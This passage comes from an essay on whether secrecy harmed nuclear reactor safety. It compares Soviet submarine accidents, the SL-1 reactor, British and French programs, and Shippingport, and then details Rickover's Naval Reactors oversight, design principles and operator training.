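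Unlike the US Navy, the Soviet Navy kept using liquid-metal-cooled reactors, building a class of submarines with them after K-27. Reistad and Ølgaard put the accident rate for liquid-metal submarines at 0.71 per boat, far above that of any water-cooled generation.

The Soviet submarine K-431 was at a shipyard in Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, on August 10, 1985. Workers had just refueled a reactor and found that its lid wasn't seated properly, so they used a crane to lift it again, with the control rods attached. A beam should have stopped the lid before the rods came too far out of the core, but someone had put it in the wrong place. The chain reaction restarted, the cooling water flashed into steam, and the explosion threw fuel out of the submarine. Ten people died at once. Ильин and colleagues count 290 others who received excessive doses, 39 of them with signs of radiation injury.

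A nearly identical accident had happened in February 1965, when workers at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, were putting the lid back on a reactor in the submarine K-11. They too had to lift it a second time with the rods attached, and had misplaced the beam. According to one of Reistad and Ølgaard's sources, they didn't understand what had gone wrong, tried again a few days later and started another chain reaction. The neutron detectors that would have warned the workers weren't running in 1965 or 1985.

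### How much of this was secrecy's fault

The repeated accident is the best evidence that secrecy made the Soviet record worse. In an open industry, every refueling crew would have studied K-11. But a navy can circulate a classified warning to its own shipyards, and it isn't clear whether the workers at Chazhma Bay had received one. Reistad and Ølgaard also report that this kind of accident can't happen on second- and third-generation Soviet submarines. The designers had apparently removed the hazard from newer boats and left it in the old ones. If so, the navy failed to spend money on a problem it knew about.

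Other causes don't depend on secrecy. Reistad and Ølgaard suspect that in the early years the Soviet Navy put the rapid growth of its fleet ahead of safety, and they are unimpressed by its safety culture throughout. On K-27, the people who knew about the danger warned their superiors, who overruled them. Publishing the coolant chemistry wouldn't have changed that decision, although fear of public blame might have.

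Accidents also became less common while the program stayed secret. Reistad and Ølgaard give 0.33 accidents per submarine built for the first generation, 0.10 for the second and 0.07 for the third. These rates seem to come from a shorter list than their full set of 110 incidents, which includes small fires. Safety improved less than the rates suggest, because newer boats had spent fewer years at sea and lack of money kept much of the fleet in port after the Soviet Union collapsed. But better designs and more experience must account for a good part of the decline.

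Secrecy clearly damaged the record of what happened. The Soviet government confirmed nothing about the K-19 submarine accident until around 1990. In 2003, the commander of the Russian Navy still acknowledged only that accident when a Norwegian environmental group inquired (Bellona, 2003). Even the doctors had incomplete figures. Ильин and colleagues count eight severe submarine accidents and 25 deaths, but an earlier review based on their institute's register found only five accidents and 12 deaths. They attribute the difference to restricted access.

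They also write that no reactor on a Soviet or Russian surface ship has ever had a significant accident. But Reistad and Ølgaard, using Russian information, describe such an accident on the civilian icebreaker Lenin in the mid-1960s. An operator drained the water from a reactor that still held its fuel, and 125 fuel elements melted or bent too badly to be pulled out.

The American and Soviet programs both hid their designs, but the Soviet Union also hid its accidents. The United States claims to have had none, and others can at least challenge that claim. Ølgaard cautions that his list may be missing more Western accidents than Soviet ones, because more is now known about the Soviet ones. That could well be true of small events, but it is hard to believe that the list is missing a Western accident like K-431.

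### An Army reactor that wasn't very secret

Ølgaard came across a Russian claim that a US Navy reactor accident had killed four people in 1954. He found no trace of it in Western sources and suspected confusion with the 1961 accident at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, which killed three people.

SL-1 was a prototype for plants that would heat and light remote Arctic radar stations. It stood on the same federal testing site as the Navy's first prototype, and the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both. On January 3, 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting the control rods after a shutdown. One of them had to lift the central rod about four inches by hand, but he lifted it about 20, for reasons no one has established. Pulling out that single rod was enough to start a runaway chain reaction, and within a few thousandths of a second the reactor, built to produce 3 megawatts,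 was producing nearly 20,000. All three men died. The control rods had been sticking for months, and strips of neutron-absorbing boron had been flaking off inside the core.

Most of the important information about the Army's SL-1 reactor was public, so it is a poor example of a secret program that failed. Argonne National Laboratory, which designed the reactor, published an analysis of its hazards before the accident and a detailed design report a few months after it. Congress's atomic energy committee printed the accident investigation that same year. It is unclear how much of the Army's wider reactor program was classified, but outsiders could learn far more about SL-1 than about any submarine reactor.

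Publishing a hazard report didn't save the three operators at SL-1, because such a report helps only if someone competent reads it and has the power to act. Several Atomic Energy Commission offices, the Army and a contractor shared responsibility for the reactor, and none of them shut it down when the control rods began to stick. Openness did help afterward. American designers adopted the rule that no single control rod should be able to start a reactor, and they could all read the reasons for it.

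### Britain and France

The Royal Navy appears to be a second secret program with a clean safety record. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*, the American, British and French navies have never had a nuclear plant accident. The association represents the nuclear industry, but there is no public evidence of a large accident in any of the three navies.

Britain's record adds less evidence than it seems to. Its first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought, ran on an American reactor, and British designers built on what they learned from it. If American methods explain the American record, they probably explain some of the British one too. The British fleet is also small. About 30 submarines, each in service for about 25 years, give roughly 750 reactor-years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 40 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, ten times the American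 figure. France is a more independent case, because the United States didn't share its reactor designs with the French, but its fleet is smaller still. In 1994 a steam leak aboard the French submarine Émeraude killed ten of the crew. The accident count leaves it out, as it does Thresher, because the leak didn't damage the reactor.

The British program is more useful as evidence about small faults. In 2000 the submarine HMS Tireless developed a crack in its reactor cooling pipes, and the Royal Navy withdrew its other attack submarines to check them for the same defect. In January 2012, operators of the British land prototype at Dounreay, in Scotland, found radioactivity in the cooling water that pointed to a microscopic breach in the metal around the fuel. The Ministry of Defence informed its internal nuclear safety regulator. Parliament and the public heard about the breach in March 2014,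 when the government announced that it would spend about £120 million to refuel a submarine as a precaution.

The British program detected the fault and spent heavily to address it. But the public didn't learn for two years that fuel in a naval reactor was damaged, and might have waited longer if the repair had been cheap. A similar breach in an American reactor could easily have stayed secret.

| Program | Secrecy | Who could halt work | Pace of design | Result |
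|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | Designs secret, doses and costs public | Naval Reactors | Fast, with full prototypes on land | No reported reactor accident |
| Soviet Navy | Designs and accidents secret | Naval command, which overruled K-27's officers | Fast, with fleet growth probably ahead of safety | Ten submarine reactor accidents |
| US Army (SL-1) | Design and accident findings largely public | Responsibility divided among several offices | Small prototype for a new type of plant | Three deaths in 1961 |
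| Royal Navy | Designs secret, some faults disclosed late | The Navy, with a regulator inside the ministry | Started from a US reactor | No reported reactor accident |
| Shippingport | Design public | Rickover's organization | About four years from contract to power | No known reactor accident |

### Shippingport

Shippingport, in the last row of the table, is the closest comparison to Naval Reactors without the secrecy. In 1953, while Rickover's group was still finishing Nautilus, the Atomic Energy Commission assigned it to build a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The station used a pressurized-water reactor like the one in Nautilus, but much larger. Clare describes the same close attention to detail and the same hard schedule, under the slogan "full Power in Fifty-Seven." The plant began producing electricity on December 18, 1957. A local utility ran it, but Rickover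 kept a representative on site who could order the reactor shut down.

The group also publicly explained how the plant worked. It held courses for engineers from private industry, and in 1958 the commission published a technical book about the reactor. Much of the world's civilian nuclear industry uses descendants of that design.

Sources differ on when Shippingport closed. Clare says it supplied electricity until 1989. Other accounts, which seem more likely to be right, say the reactor shut down in 1982 and workers finished dismantling it in 1989. The difference hardly matters for the safety comparison, because a clean record over about 25 or 32 years can only rule out accident rates above roughly one every ten years.

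Shippingport shows that Rickover's methods didn't need secrecy. The same people built a reactor there in the open, on a tight schedule, without an accident. This weakens the claim that the Navy's program was safe because it was secret. But one power station gives far too little experience to rule out that secrecy did harm on the submarines.

### What one clean record can prove

Naval Reactors is a counterexample to the claim that secret programs always fail, and the British and French naval programs probably are too. The claim that secrecy raises the risk of an accident is much harder to refute. Suppose an open version of the Navy's program would have had one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and that secrecy doubled that rate. Over 7,700 reactor-years, the open program would average 0.77 accidents and the secret one 1.54. The chance of a clean record would be 46 percent for the open program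 and 21 percent for the secret one. The Navy's clean record is therefore only about twice as likely if secrecy was harmless as if it doubled the risk, which makes the record weak evidence that secrecy was harmless.

The safer Rickover's organization is, the weaker its record becomes as evidence about secrecy. If the open program's rate were one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the two chances of a clean record would be 93 and 86 percent, so a clean record would barely help tell the two cases apart. A direct test would need an open naval fleet for comparison, but none exists because every country with nuclear submarines classifies the reactors.

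The success of Naval Reactors drew Hewlett and Duncan to it, and later admirers too. If ten secret programs each had only a 30 percent chance of a clean record, the chance that at least one would come out clean is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 percent, and people would write books about that one. Few people cite the secret American nuclear weapons plants, which have poor environmental records, as a model for anything. Someone planning a classified AI program can't know in advance whether its record will be clean or poor.

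The same caution applies to using K-19 and K-431 as proof that secrecy causes accidents, because the two navies differed in much else, including who could refuse an order and what happened to people who reported bad news. Secrecy may do the most damage where nobody inside the program wants to find the error. K-19's captain could keep quiet about a ruined pressure test and expect to get away with it. Rickover had less room for that, because classification kept out the public but not his enemies within the Navy. Edward Beach, a submarine captain who worked with him from the early days, writes in his foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990) that even a small accident would have given those many enemies the excuse to get rid of him.

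## Technical authority over design, construction and repair

Rickover expected to take the blame for any reactor accident, whoever caused it, so he tried to control every stage at which someone could cause one. His office in Washington set the requirements for each reactor plant, questioned the design, approved the procedures for building it and watched the construction. Naval Reactors still does this, and it stays responsible for a plant until the Navy has disposed of it.

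A small headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions and has always left the hands-on work to others. In the early years, headquarters had no drawing boards or test equipment, according to Hewlett and Duncan. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* reports that the program's two main laboratories now employ nearly 8,000 people, and the six shipyards that build or maintain nuclear ships employ about 70,000.

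### From requirement to disposal

Each reactor plant starts with a Navy requirement for a ship that can do a particular job. Rickover got involved even at this stage, and in 1949 his staff helped write the requirement for the first nuclear submarine. Headquarters then sets the plant's specifications, and one of two government-owned laboratories designs it. Westinghouse originally ran the Bettis laboratory, near Pittsburgh, and General Electric ran Knolls, near Schenectady, New York.

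Two groups of headquarters engineers supervised each laboratory. Project officers each oversaw every aspect of one reactor, while specialists in subjects such as shielding or metals oversaw their subject across all reactors. The overlap caused friction, but one group could catch problems the other missed.

These engineers could object and make suggestions, but Rickover didn't let them give orders. He wanted the contractor to stay responsible for the design and to prove that it would work. In practice, though, contractors tended to treat every suggestion as an order, and headquarters sometimes rejected one solution after another until the contractor proposed the one headquarters had already chosen.

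By 1951 the pressure was disrupting work at Bettis. A call from Washington about a single error could pull senior engineers into emergency meetings and away from their regular work for days. That June, three Bettis engineers and three from the government met in an isolated conference room to find out what was wrong, and they needed ten days to get past their suspicion of each other. They then settled a long argument about the control rods. The existing design used a complicated set of gears inside the reactor vessel to move the rods in groups. The six engineers decided it would never be reliable and nobody could maintain it once the reactor had run, so Bettis switched to a separate drive for each rod.

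Private companies made the components and shipyards installed them, following written procedures that only headquarters could approve. If a shipyard needed to depart from its instructions, a Bettis engineer stationed there called the laboratory and confirmed the change in writing. This was meant to stop a foreman from quietly using a similar part when the specified one ran out.

Rickover also put representatives in the shipyards who reported directly to headquarters. At Electric Boat, the Connecticut shipyard that built Nautilus, they crawled through the hulls, watched critical installations at any hour of the night and telephoned Washington every day. Headquarters often heard about a problem before the shipyard's managers did. A representative at another yard once noticed smoke while he was on the phone to Rickover. Rickover hung up, called the company's president and told him about the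 fire before the alarm sounded.

Representatives risked coming to see things the shipyard's way, and Rickover warned them against turning into a "company man." He also made his own inspections, often with little notice. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cores and Competencies*, he wanted to see the Idaho prototype site as it really was. The staff tried to predict his trips, and the groundskeepers repainted any dull fire hydrants.

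Shipyards also needed their own inspectors. In the late 1950s, Richard Broad took charge of quality inspection for nuclear work at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia. He could enter any part of the yard that did nuclear work and stop the work if he found a violation. He expected to need about 40 people, but by early 1960 he had 150 and was still hiring.

Headquarters stays involved after a ship retires. The Navy removes the fuel, cuts out the reactor compartment for disposal on land and recycles most of the rest. Engineers apply what they learn from the used fuel to new designs. The first submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and current cores last more than a million.

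### Eleven design principles

Rickover presented a list of design principles to Congress in 1982, and Duncan reprints it in his history. Most of them protect against a fairly specific kind of failure.

| Principle | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Don't commit ships and crews to highly developmental or untried systems | Discovering a basic flaw at sea |
| Provide enough redundancy | A single broken part or mistake that disables the plant |
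| Make the plant stable enough to handle expected changes with little action by operators | Routine events that use up the attention a crew needs for unusual ones |
| Keep systems simple, and rely mainly on direct control by operators | Hidden faults in automatic controls |
| Use materials proven in similar service, with the best margin for error | Corrosion, cracking and small mistakes in manufacture or repair |
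| Make suppliers run accelerated life tests on critical components | Parts that work when new but wear out early |
| Test new reactor designs in a land prototype | Faults that appear only when the whole plant runs together |
| Train operators on working reactors, not simulators | Habits learned from an imperfect imitation |
| Confirm designs with analysis, full-scale mock-ups and tests | Errors in calculation, and equipment that nobody can reach |
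| Use specially trained inspectors, and accept only equipment that meets its specification | Defective parts that get aboard because the schedule is tight |
| Concentrate on preventing accidents, not just on coping with them | Reliance on emergency systems to make up for a weak design |

The list came more than 30 years after the program began, and the early program didn't always follow it. Nautilus, for example, was a highly developmental system. Its core depended on zirconium, a metal that American industry barely knew how to make. Rickover chose it because it absorbs few neutrons, which leaves more of them to sustain the chain reaction. In 1948 the only American company making zirconium by the process that yielded the purest metal produced about 86 pounds of it. Rickover couldn't use a proven material, so he paid to produce and test zirconium. In July 1950 he authorized Bettis to build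 a plant with a capacity of 3,000 pounds a month, and it was running about twelve weeks later.

The program also made exceptions to the prototype rule. Hewlett and Duncan report that the Skate class, the first submarines the Navy built in any number after Nautilus, had no land prototype. Duncan's list of prototypes also has no separate entry for the next standard plant, the S5W, which went into nearly 100 submarines. Skipjack, the first of these, served as the test for the later ones. Headquarters presumably thought the new plants were close enough to ones it had already run. That judgment may have been sound, but anyone copying the rule would also have to decide how similar a new plant must be to an earlier one to go without a prototype.

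### Why the first plant had a hull around it

Rickover's engineers built the Nautilus prototype in the Idaho desert, where they could put the plant through harsh changes in operation and fix whatever went wrong before a crew depended on it at sea. They built it inside a section of hull, which forced them to solve problems on land that an ordinary laboratory reactor would have left unsolved. The Navy had always found steam impractical for submarines, and the engineers now had to fit steam generators, turbines, condensers and piping into a narrow hull, along with heavy shielding and enough air conditioning to keep the machinery spaces habitable.

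The Navy also couldn't settle the shape of the submarine until it knew the weight, size and position of the plant's main parts. One of Rickover's officers calculated in 1949 that the prototype would have to be running by May 1952 for the ship to be ready by January 1955. The prototype started its first chain reaction on March 30, 1953, eleven months late. The ship's own reactor followed exactly 21 months later.

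Starting work on the submarine before the prototype had run was a gamble, because a basic flaw in the design could have ruined both. There was time to correct smaller problems. Late in 1952, with the prototype almost complete, the engineers had to change its control rods from a silver-cadmium alloy to hafnium. The prototype also closely resembled a ship's plant, and Hewlett and Duncan think that is why the chief of naval operations could plan further nuclear submarines before Nautilus had gone to sea.

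### Why the Navy dropped sodium

Rickover kept both water and sodium in development as coolants because he didn't want to drop either without solid engineering data. Sodium carries heat very well and stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so a sodium-cooled plant could make hotter steam and run more efficiently than a water-cooled one. Engineers also hoped to move sodium with electromagnetic pumps, which have no moving parts and can't leak through a worn seal.

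Sodium coolant's disadvantages mattered most when something needed fixing. Neutrons from the core turn some of the sodium into sodium-24, which emits penetrating gamma rays and has a half-life of about 15 hours, so its radioactivity takes about four days to fall to 1 percent of its starting level. A crew could enter the compartment of a water-cooled plant much sooner. Sodium is solid at room temperature, so it freezes in the pipes of an idle plant unless something heats them. It also reacts violently with water, and in a steam generator only a metal wall separates the two.

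Seawolf's sodium-cooled plant worked, but Duncan reports that the program rejected it because the system was corrosive, the coolant was highly radioactive, and water suited ships far better. By the end of 1957, the year Seawolf went to sea, the Navy's building plans included converting it to a pressurized-water reactor.

Rickover could give up sodium because Nautilus already had a working alternative. If he had backed only sodium, he would have been under much more pressure to accept its faults.

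### The wrong pipe in Nautilus

On September 16, 1954, Nautilus was tied up at Electric Boat. Its reactor had not yet started, and the crew and shipyard workers were testing the steam system with steam from the dock. Commander Samuel Shor, Rickover's representative, was aboard. Shortly before midnight, a small pipe burst and filled the reactor compartment with steam. The crew shut off the supply, and nobody was badly hurt.

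The shipyard and the Navy's regular inspectors had been responsible for checking that piping, but Rickover quickly took the lead in finding the cause. The specification called for seamless pipe, which has no lengthwise weld that pressure could split. Someone had installed ordinary stanchion pipe, the kind used for posts and railings. Electric Boat had also built parts of the two land prototypes, so they could have had the same mistake.

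After two weeks of investigation into the burst pipe, Carleton Shugg, a senior executive at Electric Boat, concluded that nobody could reliably tell welded pipe from seamless once it was in place, so the shipyard would have to rip out all the suspect small piping. Edward Beach, in his foreword to Duncan's book, describes tearing out finished work on mere suspicion as typical of Rickover. Hewlett and Duncan, however, attribute the conclusion in this case to Shugg, whose company carried out the work. That fits Rickover's usual method, in which headquarters pressed the question until the contractor reached the answer.

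Hewlett and Duncan don't say how long the pipe replacement delayed Nautilus. They describe her as a few weeks from sea trials when the pipe burst, and she sailed four months later, on January 17, 1955. The delay could have been two or three months, although other work may account for some of it. But she sailed only 16 days after Rickover's target of January 1.

The Navy's inquiry mainly blamed Electric Boat for failing to control what left its warehouse and, to a lesser extent, the Navy officer supervising construction, whose staff had missed the substitution. It found that inspection was generally worse in shipyards than in other industries, and worse in the Navy's yards than in private ones. Rickover then required a permanent mark stamped into each pipe so that anyone could identify it after installation. The Navy's shipbuilding bureau didn't set up a quality control office until 1959,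 after several further expensive mistakes.

The inspectors let the wrong pipe through, and Rickover's representative missed it too. A pressure test found it before the reactor had run. The incident supports testing a complete system under safe conditions, and accepting months of delay over parts that might have been fine, more than it supports inspection.

Rickover could press for changes anywhere on Nautilus, but on later ships built to an established design, his formal control covered only the reactor plant. Other parts of the Navy were responsible for Thresher's suspect seawater piping.

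### What made the authority work

Rickover used the same methods on Westinghouse and General Electric, with very different results. Westinghouse had created Bettis for the Navy project, and its president was determined to make it succeed. General Electric had other work at Knolls, and its president regarded Rickover as one customer among many. Rickover later summed up the company's attitude as "Give us money, do not bother us, and we will do the job." He tried holding the same kind of private meetings at Knolls that had worked at Bettis, but the participants gave up after a few sessions. Knolls eventually became a very good engineering laboratory, but Hewlett and Duncan think the fight took up a great deal of both sides' time and effort.

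A statute now sets out the director's responsibilities, but Rickover would have achieved little through formal powers without control over money and contracts. In January 1950 he asked the Navy's own shipyard at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, to work on the first two submarines. The commander said he couldn't spare the people, so Rickover used the man's telephone to call Electric Boat. The company, which was building highway bridges to stay in business, agreed to consider both submarines. Rickover gradually took control of the rest of the supply chain. By 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission's offices in Pittsburgh and Schenectady, which oversaw the two laboratories, worked only on naval reactors and reported directly to him.

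Headquarters' control of the budget would have been dangerous if its staff couldn't judge the work. Government project officers of the time usually administered contracts and left technical decisions to the experts they had hired. Rickover wanted officials who could tell when the experts were wrong. He sent his staff to reactor engineering courses that he had helped set up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge. Where basic data didn't exist, headquarters organized the research and had the results compiled in about a dozen handbooks, on subjects from shielding to corrosion. Staff also stayed long enough that a contractor couldn't simply wait for a difficult official to move on. When Rickover left in 1982, the program's hundred most senior members had been in it for an average of 15 years.

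The program also benefited from building a few designs many times. Bettis designed the reactors for 171 cores manufactured between 1951 and 1966, and 110 of those cores were for the S5W. A small staff can know one plant extremely well, and when a fault turns up in one ship, they know where to look in the others. The risk is that every ship with the same design will share any flaw nobody has noticed.

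Even standard parts needed close attention. Commercial manufacturers that copied the Bettis process for making reactor cores found that it could go out of control for reasons they did not understand. Rickover used this to argue against letting the regular Navy buy cores, since it had no people trained to supervise the work. A program that often changed its designs would have had to repeat that learning each time, and its headquarters would have found it much harder to keep up.

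### Objections and the program's defense

This supervision is expensive, though Hewlett and Duncan don't separate its cost from that of the rest of the program. Shipyards had to hire inspectors, keep nuclear work apart from other work and redo anything doubtful. New York Shipbuilding won contracts for two submarines with a low bid. Rickover suspected the company had bid low because it didn't understand how much inspection the work required. It finished the submarines only after severe difficulties, and the yard later closed. The heavy components of a naval reactor now take four to eight years to make.

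The program defends its costs by arguing that cheaper alternatives give up something important. Duncan says the Navy could have smaller, lighter and cheaper nuclear ships if it accepted less shielding, worse living conditions and fewer spare components. Spending heavily on inspection also makes practical sense, because nobody can reach some parts of the plant while the reactor is running. These are reasons for high standards in general, but they don't show that every requirement was worth its cost. Outsiders can't check that without the design data.

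A more serious complaint is that Naval Reactors blocked better kinds of reactor. Critics in the Navy and the Defense Department found it hard to believe that nothing better than pressurized water had been found. The program did examine the main alternatives. According to Duncan, a gas-cooled reactor would have needed impossibly durable fuel, and organic coolants broke down under radiation into a tar-like substance that fouled the plant. Rickover also had some outside support. When a group of companies proposed a gas-cooled destroyer in 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission's own reactor experts thought the design unpromising.

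Duncan, who wrote his history for the Department of Energy, acknowledges the suspicion that Naval Reactors favored the design it already controlled. He replies that other navies and civilian power companies worldwide also chose pressurized water. This support is weaker than it seems, because Rickover's group built the Shippingport power station and taught the industry how it worked. Two of the commission's reactor officials, Lawrence Hafstad and Stuart McLain, had opposed giving him that project in 1953. They expected him to build a working plant quickly but leave little room for comparing other designs, and they wanted to spend some months doing that first. They were probably right about the trade-off. Later builders had good reason to choose the reactor with the most experience behind it, whether or not it was the best possible.

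The program also depends heavily on one office being right. Hewlett and Duncan describe headquarters meetings where junior engineers could shout at Rickover, and where he expected people who had lost an argument to raise it again if they still thought they were right. Beach, however, writes that there was "only one ultimate authority" in these discussions, and that people who were slow to see this were likely to lose their jobs. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Rickover could welcome technical argument and still leave nobody in a position to overrule him.

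Rickover's caution also shaped what the Navy's ships could do. The first plan, in 1957, for a submarine to carry Polaris nuclear missiles called for safe operation under the polar ice. Rickover thought this unacceptable without two reactors and two propellers, because a submarine that loses its only reactor under the ice may have nowhere to surface. No such plant had yet been proven at sea, so the Navy dropped the requirement. The next year Nautilus, with one reactor and two propellers, crossed under the North Pole. One successful voyage didn't prove that regular patrols there would be safe, but officers who wanted them could reasonably have asked for a second opinion.

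Rickover answered such complaints by saying that somebody has to be responsible, and that unless you can name the person, nobody is. The divided responsibility for the Army's SL-1 reactor supports his view. This is a good reason to have one office make the decisions, but it doesn't follow that nobody outside the office should be able to check its decisions.

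## Selection, training and daily discipline

The people running a nuclear ship's reactor at sea are mostly in their twenties, and nobody from headquarters is aboard to correct them. Rickover thought their selection and training mattered at least as much as anything else in the program. In May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, a House subcommittee asked him to explain his approach to nuclear safety, and he spent most of his written testimony on how the Navy trains its operators. *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) describes this training in more detail than almost any other public document. Nuclear Regulatory Commission chairman Hendrie (1979) wrote to Rickover that the training section was especially helpful, and the civilian industry later borrowed from it.

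Rickover's figures describe the program in 1979, but the basic sequence has changed little. Officers still have a final interview with the director, then spend about six months in a classroom and another six at a working reactor plant.

### One officer's path

By 1979, more than 95 percent of the program's new officers came straight from the Naval Academy or a civilian college. The Navy's personnel bureau checked their grades and their courses in mathematics and science. A record of frequent traffic violations could keep a candidate out if it suggested recklessness. Anyone who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy left the program for good, however well they did afterward. Candidates who passed this screening went to Washington for interviews with several of Rickover's senior staff and then with Rickover himself.

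These interviews became famous. Candidates told stories of a chair with shortened front legs, and of waiting in a closet after giving an answer Rickover disliked. Jimmy Carter, interviewed in the early 1950s, recalled that when he admitted he hadn't always done his best at the Naval Academy, Rickover asked why not and ended the conversation. In 1992, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster* said that such stories had obscured the selection process and often distorted its purpose.

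Senior officers repeatedly urged Rickover to drop the interviews. They wanted him to publish academic standards, admit everyone who met them and let the weaker students fail during the course. He replied that the interviews caught people who would fail despite good grades. His more basic reason was that some candidates could pass every exam and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea. He may have been right, but this is hard to test because the people he rejected never ran a naval reactor.

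Successful candidates went to Nuclear Power School, then in Orlando, Florida. Its exams had no multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. Students with below-average grades had to sign in whenever they studied, so that an adviser could compare their hours with their results.

The officer then moved to one of eight prototypes. He spent the first five weeks mostly in class and was on site 12 hours a day, partly because he couldn't take his classified homework home. He had to trace the plant's pipes and cables by hand and draw systems from memory. By the time he finished, he had spent about four hours on each of some 60 systems.

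Next the officer ran the plant while an instructor watched. Before he started a pump, the instructor might ask him what each step was for and what would happen if he skipped it. At one prototype, officers stood at least 180 hours of training watches (shifts on duty), 70 percent of that time at the enlisted sailors' stations. Three examiners then watched the officer run the whole plant, and all three had to pass him. He also faced an oral board of four people, any one of whom could fail him. Instructors signed each trainee's record about a thousand times, and the plants embossed certain signatures to guard against improper signing.

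Rickover refused to train beginners on simulators. When a student makes a mistake on a simulator, he said, the instructor moves the switch back, and the student learns that mistakes have no consequences. Instructors could not safely stage a serious accident on the real reactors used instead, so crews had to practice for the worst emergencies by walking through the response or reacting to imitation symptoms. The program has since added simulators alongside its working plants.

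| Stage | Time in 1979 | Main tests for an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Power School | 6 months, about 700 class hours | A two-hour exam about every ten days and a four-hour final |
| Prototype | 26 weeks | Graded watches, an eight-hour written exam and an oral board |
| First ship | 3 to 6 months to qualify to supervise the plant on watch | Training watches, with written and oral exams |
| Qualification as chief engineer | After at least two years on a nuclear ship | A written exam of seven and a half hours and three interviews in Washington |
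| Preparation for command | 13 weeks at headquarters | A written exam in every subject and an oral board on reactor safety |

Even after such careful selection, about 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted trainees failed academically during the first year. Rickover personally approved the removal of any officer from Nuclear Power School. Enlisted sailors who failed had already trained as mechanics or electricians in ordinary Navy schools, so they could go straight to a conventionally powered ship. This must have made it easier to fail them.

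Qualification also expired. An officer had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month to stay on his ship's list of qualified watchstanders. If he spent more than six months away from a watch station, he had to qualify for it again from the beginning. Everyone had to requalify every two years.

Outside examiners tested the whole crew once a year. Rickover's staff did this until 1967, when the chief of naval operations set up boards in the Atlantic and Pacific fleets to conduct the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. Four nuclear-trained officers came aboard for two to five days. Their leader had commanded a nuclear ship, and the other three had been chief engineers. They reviewed the ship's records, tested the crew and watched drills. The boards carried out more than 180 examinations a year, including some at bases and on support ships that handled radioactive work.

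Rickover called these boards outside and independent. They were independent of the ship, but every examiner had come up through the same program, and Rickover reviewed their results. Examiners with that background know where a crew might cut corners, but they are also likely to share the program's assumptions about what is worth checking. Rickover's own staff still examined any ship with a new reactor core, usually four to six weeks before startup, which he personally authorized.

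### The working rules

Four months after his testimony, Rickover wrote an article on management for the first issue of a new government magazine. Yang reprinted it in 2025 in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. Rickover expected the article to have no effect, because he didn't think anyone could learn management by reading about it, but he listed nine principles: ownership, responsibility, attention to detail, priorities, knowing what is going on, hard work, checking up, formality and facing the facts. By ownership he meant that people should treat a job as theirs indefinitely and not as a step to the next one. Some of this is advice any strict boss might give, but the reactor program backed several of the principles with specific rules.

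Crews had to strictly follow written procedures, which were drafted and approved by people who knew the plant's design. A sailor on watch couldn't be expected to know every calculation behind them, so a shortcut that looked harmless to him might remove the protection against a fault he had never seen. Inspectors could also compare the crew's actions with the written procedures. But a procedure can be wrong, as Thresher's scram procedure probably was, which is one good reason for instructors to ask trainees why each step is there.

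Formal communication guards against misunderstandings. A sailor who receives an order repeats it back before acting, so that both people can catch a misheard word. Drilling Contractor (2013), a trade magazine that recommended the nuclear Navy's habits to the oil industry, adds that people never give orders in hushed tones, because others nearby need to hear them and step in if something sounds wrong. Rickover also applied formality to written records, because he valued being able to look back several years and find the reason for a decision. Without that record, a later engineer might remove a safeguard because nobody remembers what it was for.

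A second person checking the work catches mistakes that even careful people make. During manufacture, an independent inspector had to sign at many points that the work was right. On watch, crew members are supposed to correct one another, including their seniors, a practice the Navy calls forceful backup. But the check is worthless if the second person trusts the first and signs without looking, and it may do harm if the first person relies on it and becomes less careful.

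Ships also had to report small faults in the propulsion plant, so that headquarters could find patterns before an accident happened. The same bad circuit repair on many ships, for example, suggests a problem with the training rather than with one technician. Around 1977, Rickover learned that electronics technicians lacked the skill to maintain their equipment, and he had the prototype sites teach them a five-week repair course.

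He also required the captain of every nuclear ship to write to him periodically about plant problems and training. At the prototypes, several people wrote to him every week, including contractor managers, the senior naval officer and members of a separate evaluation group. In the article Yang reprinted, Rickover says he wanted these reports to explain in plain English what problems the writer had found, what he was doing about them and what help he needed. He had no patience for "management information systems," which he considered a way to avoid hard work. The letters bypassed the layers of managers whose summaries can make a serious problem sound minor. They also made it riskier to hide something, because another person at the same plant might mention it that week. The resident representatives in the shipyards gave him a similar check on his contractors.

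The last principle is that managers must face the facts when the news is bad. Rickover warned that people who have put years into a project will hope it works out even when the evidence is against it. He thought they must be ready to stop work and rebuild, whatever the cost and delay.

Rickover didn't think anyone could pick a few of these practices and expect them to work. In his testimony, he described an admiral who had engineering trouble on conventional ships and asked for a copy of one procedure for identifying faulty equipment. Rickover said the procedure hadn't solved the admiral's problem, and gave the request as an example of looking for a magic checklist. The practices plausibly depend on each other, but this claim is very hard to disprove, because whenever a copy fails, an admirer of the original can say that it left something out.

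### What the researchers found

*Culture and High Reliability*, a page from the management research podcast Talking About Organizations, traces the term "high reliability organization" to a 1987 paper by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They belonged to a Berkeley group that studied air traffic control, an electric utility and two aircraft carriers, partly by watching the crews at sea. They wanted to explain how an organization can centralize the knowledge needed to run a complicated technology and still let people on the spot act quickly enough to stop a failure.

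Researchers found that flight deck crews on the carriers followed rank during routine work but deferred to whoever knew most when things got busy. Even the most junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw something dangerous. Crews also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. The researchers often tell of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Aircraft already in the air had to land ashore while the crew searched for it, and his superiors publicly commended him the next day.

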